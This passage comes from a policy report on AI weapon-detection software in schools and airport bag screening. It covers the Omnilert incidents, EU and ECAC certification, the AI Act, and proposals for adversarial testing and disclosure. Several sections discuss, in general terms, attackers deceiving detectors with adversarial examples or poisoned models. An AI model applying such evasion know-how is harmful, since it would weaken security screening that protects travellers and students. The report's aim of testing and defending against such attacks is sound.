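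A survivor later sued Omnilert. In a reply published by WPLN, a Nashville radio station, the company said that the district had connected only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the cafeteria camera pointed away from the part of the room where the shooting took place. It also recommended using the software alongside other technology and trained staff. Landes reports in *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student* that after the shooting, the company removed a claim about saving lives from its marketing.

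Both explanations attribute the failure to poor camera images. If either is right, the failure shows how little protection the product gives where the cameras cannot see a gun properly, but it is almost no evidence of how well the model recognises one in a good image. Bag screening has a similar problem with areas too dense to inspect, although every bag does pass through the scanner. Outside experts could test both explanations by examining the stored footage.

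In Baltimore County, Maryland, the same company's software made the opposite mistake. The school system had connected it to more than 7,000 cameras in 165 schools. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about a student who was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
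| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The principal had not seen the cancellation, according to Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun*. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old, and found no weapon.

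Omnilert said that the image closely resembled a gun, that people had verified it before passing it on, and that the system had worked as designed. The last claim is accurate in that the software is supposed to send uncertain images to people, but it is hard to accept as a defence of the whole arrangement. The company's reviewers made the same mistake as the software. A second group corrected it within two minutes, but the correction did not reach the person who acted on the alert.

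The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education found no bias in the system, concluded that the student's hand movement, not the bag itself, had set off the alert, and called for more training. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* adds that the inspector general found a failure in how the school delegated authority, and that the principal had apparently never been trained on the system.

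School officials agreed that staff needed retraining. City and county politicians also called for a review of AI security contracts, according to Parker and Pryce in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

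With so many cameras, a school system has to expect false alerts. If each of the 7,000 cameras produced one a year, staff would handle about 19 a day. A cancellation therefore has to quickly reach everyone who received the original alert. The same applies at an airport where one computer serves many lanes and several teams see its alarms.

### Newer cases from 2026

False alarms can also lead a school to give up on a detector. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off CurvePoint's Wi-AI because it kept mistaking everyday objects for guns. The school was one of several helping to train the product, so its experience is not a fair measure of a finished system. But the false alarms led to the result that an attacker trying to disable a detector would want, without any attack. A school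 that switches off a detector after an unusual run of false alarms should check whether somebody caused them.

Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where a detection system did identify six real firearms. That result is valuable for the district, but news reports seldom include the number of guns a system missed or false alarms it raised. They also tend to cover dramatic cases, so counting reports would not show how often such systems work.

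### How a deliberate attack would differ

The Antioch and Baltimore County cases show that a gun can go undetected and a harmless student can face armed police without anyone trying to deceive the software. To attribute a similar failure to deliberate deception, investigators would need evidence, beyond the failure itself, that someone had designed the input, altered the model or interfered with the equipment. Repeated misses of the same unusual kind would be more suspicious, especially if the detector easily found similar items in other images.

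Smugglers also have little reason to study a checkpoint's detector when the checkpoint has so many ordinary weaknesses. The testers of 2015 and 2017 got most of their items through, and there is no public report that they attacked machine-learning software to do it. If software and procedures improve, the ordinary weaknesses will become harder to exploit, and deceiving the detector may become more attractive. The absence of known attacks so far is therefore weak evidence about the risk at a checkpoint that relies on the software to decide which images people see.

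The airport tests are also weak evidence for other kinds of screening. Cargo and post contain different objects from cabin bags, and nobody stands beside a parcel while staff inspect it. Regular visitors and suppliers to prisons can observe the same routine for months. Failure rates from US airports, or from cameras in school corridors, should not replace measurements at those sites.

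## Certification, law and independent oversight

EU law lets an airport release a cabin bag without anyone viewing its image if both an explosives detection system (EDS) and automated prohibited items detection (APID) software have checked the bag. This rule is in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which amended the EU's detailed aviation security rules and has applied since 1 April 2023.

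| Equipment | Who or what examines each image | What happens to a suspicious bag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain X-ray | A screener | Staff reject or rescreen any bag the screener cannot clear |
| EDS without APID software | A screener | Staff screen the bag again by another method. If the airport installed the EDS before 1 July 2023, a screener may clear the alarm unless the object remains unclear |
| EDS with APID software | A screener or the software | After an explosives alarm, staff screen the bag again by another method. After an APID alarm, a screener decides |

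Software may therefore help a screener at a plain X-ray machine, but cannot replace the screener's look at the image. An airport that adds APID software to an older EDS also loses the exemption in the middle row, so its screeners can no longer dismiss an explosives alarm just by looking at the image. In the experiments on screeners, people who could dismiss alarms this way did so for about half of the true alarms for bombs that were hard to recognise. The stricter rule may well make up for the images that nobody views when the threat is an explosive, but not when it is a gun or knife, because a screener can still clear an APID alarm on the screen.

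The same viewing rules cover bags that airport staff carry into restricted areas. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449*, an amendment of February 2026, changed the standards for EDS equipment but not the rules on viewing images.

### Standards the public cannot read

The 2023 regulation is much more specific about explosives than about weapons. An EDS has to find explosives whatever their shape, position or orientation, and must also raise an alarm when something in the bag prevents it from checking. APID software only has to "be able to detect" prohibited items and signal them with an alarm. The regulation provides for three APID standards, but their content is in another document, Decision C(2015) 8005.

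That decision contains classified information. Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation, quotes an official notice about a December 2025 draft amendment to the decision. The Commission gave the draft to the European Parliament and the Council, and planned to notify member states of the final text without publishing it. According to its title, the draft clarifies, simplifies and strengthens "certain specific aviation security measures". Outsiders cannot tell whether those measures include the APID standards.

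Elected representatives can examine the rules, but independent researchers cannot. The public has no way of knowing whether the standards already require tests against deliberate attacks.

### What a place on the European list means

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) evaluates equipment against these standards through its common evaluation process. According to an older presentation on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) website, a manufacturer requests a test, a participating laboratory carries it out using a common method, a management group endorses the report, and ECAC then publishes the names of products that met the standard.

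ECAC states that its common evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification", although suppliers and the trade press call it certification. Each country's aviation security authority decides whether its airports may use a product. At EU airports, most equipment installed since October 2020, including APID software, must also have an "EU Stamp" or have one pending. A product that passes the common evaluation is automatically eligible for the stamp.

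National certification can also come before ECAC listing. SeeTrue had a Dutch national certification in April 2025, nine months before its software appeared on the ECAC list (SeeTrue, 2026). Passenger Terminal Today reports that Smiths Detection's product also had earlier approvals in the Netherlands and Germany.

ECAC's list of 28 July 2026 includes only two software developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection. SeeTrue's entry covers CT scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan, and Smiths Detection's covers one of its own scanner models. Both products meet Standard 1, though the public documents do not explain how it differs from the other two standards. ECAC usually updates its lists every quarter, so a later edition may include more developers.

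Each entry on ECAC's list specifies the scanner hardware, the version of the detection algorithm, the trays and a document describing how staff use the system. The result is valid only for that combination. This restriction is sensible because some laboratory detectors performed badly on unfamiliar scanners, but suppliers keep changing their products. The April 2026 list gave one hardware version for the Smiths Detection scanner, while the July list gives two, along with two versions of the algorithm.

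In between, the entry records a configuration change on 20 May, which the management group endorsed as "not-affecting detection". A further notification on 28 July lacks that mark, which suggests it followed new testing. The list does not show what changed on either date or what evidence persuaded the group.

For a retrained model, an unchanged detection rate would be poor evidence that nothing important had changed. Suppose testers run the old and new versions on the same *n* bags with prohibited items. If the old version alone finds *b* of the items and the new version alone finds *c*, the detection rate changes by

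*D*_new − *D*_old = (*c* − *b*) / *n*

If, in a test of 1,000 bags, the new version misses 30 items that the old one found (*b*) and finds 30 that the old one missed (*c*), the detection rate stays the same. But an attacker needs only one of the 30 newly missed arrangements. An authority should therefore ask for *b* as well as the two detection rates, and have an expert look for a pattern among the new misses.

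### The AI Act's indirect route into aviation

The EU's AI Act mentions deliberate attacks on learned models. Article 15 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, suppliers must also state such a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The full text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

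Article 15, however, requires those measures only "where appropriate" and specifies neither a test nor a pass mark. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and differences between their wording and the terms used in machine-learning research. The word "robustness" could cause confusion, because researchers use it for resistance both to attacks and to innocent changes, such as a new scanner, while Article 15 deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity and with errors and faults under robustness. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe a detector as robust after testing it only on noisy images and not against attacks.

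Article 15 of the AI Act does not directly bind suppliers of airport screening software. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles of the Act apply to products under certain older EU laws, including the main aviation security regulation. Article 102 adds a paragraph to that regulation. It requires the Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it adopts detailed measures on the specification, approval or use of security equipment that involves AI (European Commission's *Article 102*). The Commission must therefore consider attacks on the software, but it decides what suppliers have to do about them.

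Article 102 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Commission wrote the APID rules of 2023 and the amendment of February 2026 before that date, so it was under no such duty at the time. Its next measures on APID software will be the first real test of the article, though few people will see the result if those measures go into the classified decision.

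Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with regulated products. It will not directly bind airport screening software. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. That should not weaken Article 102, which refers to AI systems in general. But Article 102 covers only aviation, so the same software at a courthouse or stadium would have to meet Article 15 only if the Act classed that use as high-risk.

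None of these public texts requires a test against an adaptive attacker. Article 15 comes closest, because any serious assessment of protection against adversarial examples has to consider an attacker who knows the defence. But a supplier could argue that testing against a few standard attacks was "appropriate", and nothing in the article clearly rules this out.

### British, American and international rules

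The 2023 regulation does not apply in the United Kingdom, which had already left the EU, but British authorities still contribute to the ECAC evaluation. The government's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* states that equipment must meet UK and international standards before airports use it, and that laboratories in the UK and ECAC-recognised centres elsewhere in Europe do the testing. The Department for Transport publishes its own approvals, such as *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025). These lists show which machines an airport may buy, but not whether a person has to view every image.

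In the United States, the TSA qualifies equipment against its own standards, according to the trade site Aviation Souk. The TSA joined the European evaluation as an associated authority in June 2025. This could reduce duplicate testing, but a European listing does not count as American approval. One Smiths Detection scanner for hold baggage and cargo has separate results from the American and European systems (Passenger Terminal Today).

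That scanner also qualifies under the US SAFETY Act, which limits a supplier's liability for claims related to terrorism. The limit encourages companies to offer security equipment they might otherwise consider too risky to sell. It also weakens one financial reason to look for attacks that the official tests leave out, which makes the content of those tests more important.

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets minimum security standards in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention and leaves countries to choose and approve their own equipment. Its 2025 assembly revised resolutions on aviation security and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026). As the Commission describes them, the resolutions cover general matters, such as evolving threats and a holistic approach to cyber risks,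 and do not set out a test for APID software.

The EU accepts security standards in the United States, Canada, Singapore, Montenegro, Serbia and the UK as equivalent to its own, which can spare connecting passengers a second screening. If software at the first airport misses a weapon in a bag, the second airport may never scan that bag. Countries with such agreements therefore have a direct interest in knowing whether staff in partner countries view every image and how those countries test the software.

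### Attack tests before approval and after updates

Making attack tests a condition of approval would be the most direct improvement. An authority would set the maximum share of attacked bags that may pass without an alarm, and independent testers who know the system would try to exceed it.

Requiring an attack test would expose weaknesses and also reward suppliers for fixing them. Adversarial training can make a detector harder to fool, but it can also slightly lower accuracy on ordinary bags. If the official test uses only ordinary bags, a supplier that accepts this loss may look worse than a competitor that ignores attacks.

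The main drawback is the demand on laboratory time, which is already scarce. ECAC's *CEP test centres review testing activities and strengthen coordination for 2026 activities* (2026) mentions more than 100 tests allocated for 2025 and early 2026, and further requests waiting. In October 2025, ECAC told manufacturers that it was working to address a shortage of test capacity and had made an exception that spring by recognising outside test results for one type of explosives detector. Testing delays can also hold back the rules. The February 2026 amendment postponed a deadline for upgrading trace detectors because laboratories had not finished testing the new algorithms.

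Manufacturers could also object that a pass would cover only the attacks the testers tried, and that companies would train their software for the test. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping the attacks secret and changing them regularly, and approvals could expire after a fixed time. If there are too few specialists to attack every product, authorities could start with the products that airports want to use for alarm-only viewing.

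Updates raise a harder problem. If each one needs a full retest, an airport may have to keep running software with a known weakness while the repaired version waits for a laboratory. Letting suppliers install updates without retesting would avoid the delay, but the original approval would soon mean little.

The amount of retesting should depend on the change. A new tray may need only a brief check. If the software around the model changes, testers could run both versions on recorded images and compare the alarms. A retrained model should go through the bag-by-bag comparison and new attack tests. In an emergency, an authority could allow an update immediately, provided screeners view every image until the tests are complete.

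This works only if the authority knows what changed. According to ECAC's list, manufacturers supply the information about each configuration, so the laboratory should also compare the model files itself. ECAC has a procedure for reviewing changes, which an expert from the Dutch research organisation TNO presented at its *15th information session for security equipment manufacturers* (2024). Publishing which kinds of change can be exempt from retesting would reveal little to an attacker and let outsiders judge whether the procedure suits learned models.

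### Checks on systems in use

Having screeners review a random sample of the images that raise no alarm takes much less work than having them view every image. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and very few prohibited items, screeners who view only the images that raise an alarm see about 50 of every 1,000. Reviewing a random tenth of the other 950 adds 95, which nearly triples the number they view, to about 145.

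Timing is a more serious difficulty. If the reviewer sees the image only after the passenger has collected the bag, finding a prohibited item could mean searching or even evacuating a terminal. To avoid this, the lane would have to hold the selected bags until someone had viewed their images, which would sacrifice some of the speed that airports bought the software for. A delayed review can still measure performance, but cannot stop a prohibited item at the checkpoint.

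The EU's viewing rule does not forbid such a review, and the main aviation security regulation lets member states apply stricter measures. A national authority could therefore require the review without new EU legislation.

Incident reporting would help authorities find patterns that staff at a single airport cannot see. If staff at each airport discover one unexplained miss every two years, they will probably treat it as an isolated error. But 40 airports with the same software would together report 20 misses a year, and investigators could compare the images.

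The European Commission has proposed an EU system for reporting aviation security occurrences, and ECAC's October 2025 newsletter mentions draft papers on occurrence reporting, threat image projection and acceptance tests for equipment. The published descriptions do not specify whether screening software missing a prohibited item would count as an occurrence. Such a miss should count even when the item was a forgotten pocket knife, because the same weakness could later let a more dangerous item through.

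Airports and screeners may fear that reports will lead to blame, and the collected reports would be valuable to an attacker. Protecting staff who report honestly and restricting access to the reports would reduce both risks. Nobody can report an attack that they did not notice, so reporting works best alongside random review.

Better inspection of the computers also matters. In 2025, the European Commission and national authorities assessed the risks to detection equipment at airports, ports and borders under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The most serious of the 13 risk scenarios they described included dependence on a few manufacturers, access to equipment during installation or maintenance, and malware. They also found that countries followed different practices and had no common security protocols. This assessment is more recent than the 2014 examinations of American scanners,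 but the published summary does not give the number of machines with these weaknesses.

The Commission had seven full-time aviation security inspectors in 2025, supported by about 70 national auditors, and carried out 12 initial airport inspections. It found room for improvement in several areas, including screening and cybersecurity. A team of this size can check whether airports follow the rules, but it could not also examine learned models without specialists and a separate budget.

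### Limits on alarm-only viewing

A complete ban on alarm-only viewing would be the simplest protection against an attack that suppresses alarms. However, the experiments with difficult explosives suggest that airports gain more by searching every bag that raises an alarm than by having screeners look at all the others. An airport that had to pay for both might search less thoroughly.

Conditional permission seems better. Authorities could allow alarm-only viewing for products that have passed an attack test, require random review, and withdraw permission as soon as someone demonstrates a serious weakness. They could also require a physical search after every APID alarm for a gun or knife, unless a second screener agrees to clear it.

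Withdrawing permission for alarm-only viewing works only if airports can go back to viewing every image. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, screeners would have to view about twenty times as many images, which an airport that had cut staff to match the lighter work could not manage overnight. In 2025, a cyberattack on Collins Aerospace's MUSE system forced several major European airports to process passengers manually, and the Commission reports long queues, delays and cancellations. That system did not screen bags, but a sudden return to full viewing would cause similar problems. Airports should therefore keep enough trained screeners for a temporary return to full viewing and practise it regularly. Airports could fairly object that this would use up part of the savings, but the expense should be included in any estimate of what alarm-only viewing costs.

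### Independent researchers

Approved laboratories test equipment against a standard, and independent researchers can examine whether that standard covers the right things. A university team examined a full-body scanner in 2014, after airports had stopped using it. With regular access to current equipment, researchers could report their findings while the equipment is still in use.

Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to resist giving researchers access to their equipment. Researchers might expose trade secrets or publish a usable attack, and every visitor needs supervision. Manufacturers also currently have considerable control over access. According to ECAC's list, even the official evaluation of SeeTrue's software on another company's scanner had that company's support and consent.

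An authority could approve a scanner only if the supplier agrees to give vetted researchers limited access to it. The researchers would work in a government laboratory, where they could test the complete system but not take the model away. The agreement should give the authority and the supplier time to repair a weakness, but neither should be able to suppress the general result indefinitely. Otherwise, researchers who need permission for their next project might avoid embarrassing findings.

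### Secrecy and disclosure

The case for secrecy is stronger for screening software than for many other security products. A list of what a detector must find also reveals what it may miss. Encryption designers can publish their methods because the protection depends on a secret key, which users can replace if it leaks. A detector has no such key, so if someone publishes a working attack, the supplier has to retrain the model, have it evaluated and install it at every airport. The attack may work at all of them in the meantime.

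But secrecy also keeps warnings from people who could act on them. In one extreme example, the TSA's own leaders were not allowed to see a finding from US covert tests. Airports that cannot see a product's test results have to rely more on the supplier, and the Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv is a good reason to be wary of that. Secrecy also doesn't protect against attackers who discover a weakness on their own.

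The researchers behind the 2023 *X-Adv* attack privately warned suppliers of detection equipment and an airport that used it, and published their results at a computer security conference. The warnings gave the companies a chance to investigate. Publication allowed other laboratories to build on the work, but also made it available to anyone who wanted to deceive a detector.

Researchers who find a flaw in screening software should notify the aviation security authority as well as the supplier and the airport, because the authority can warn every airport and order temporary measures. The supplier can retrain its model, but it cannot decide how airports use the software. Although an airport cannot repair the model, it can have screeners view every image. Other airports with similar software may not have heard about the problem.

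Researchers who find a flaw in screening software may need to wait longer before publishing than is usual in computer security, where they often give a company about 90 days. Nine months passed between SeeTrue's Dutch certification and its ECAC listing. Although that delay did not involve a repair, and the evaluation itself may have taken less time, it suggests that a retrained model might not reach airports within 90 days. Waiting without a final date would be just as unsatisfactory as setting too short a deadline, because the supplier would have little reason to hurry.

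Authorities could also publish a summary of each attack test and restrict the details. CASRA took this approach with its 2023 survey of APID suppliers, publishing one version with the companies' consent and giving a fuller one, with additional material on certification, only to project members and regulators. The public summary of an attack test would name the product and software version, the test date and the laboratory, and state whether the testers knew the defence and whether the product passed. The attacks themselves and the results for each kind of item would go only to people who needed them to repair or regulate the system.

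Whether to publish overall detection rates is a harder question, because a high rate might deter an attacker and a low one might encourage an attempt. If an agency published only good results, its silence would suggest a bad one. A fixed rule, such as always publishing whether a product passed and never publishing its exact rate, would avoid this problem. The public would still learn whether anyone had tested the software against deception before an airport relied on it.
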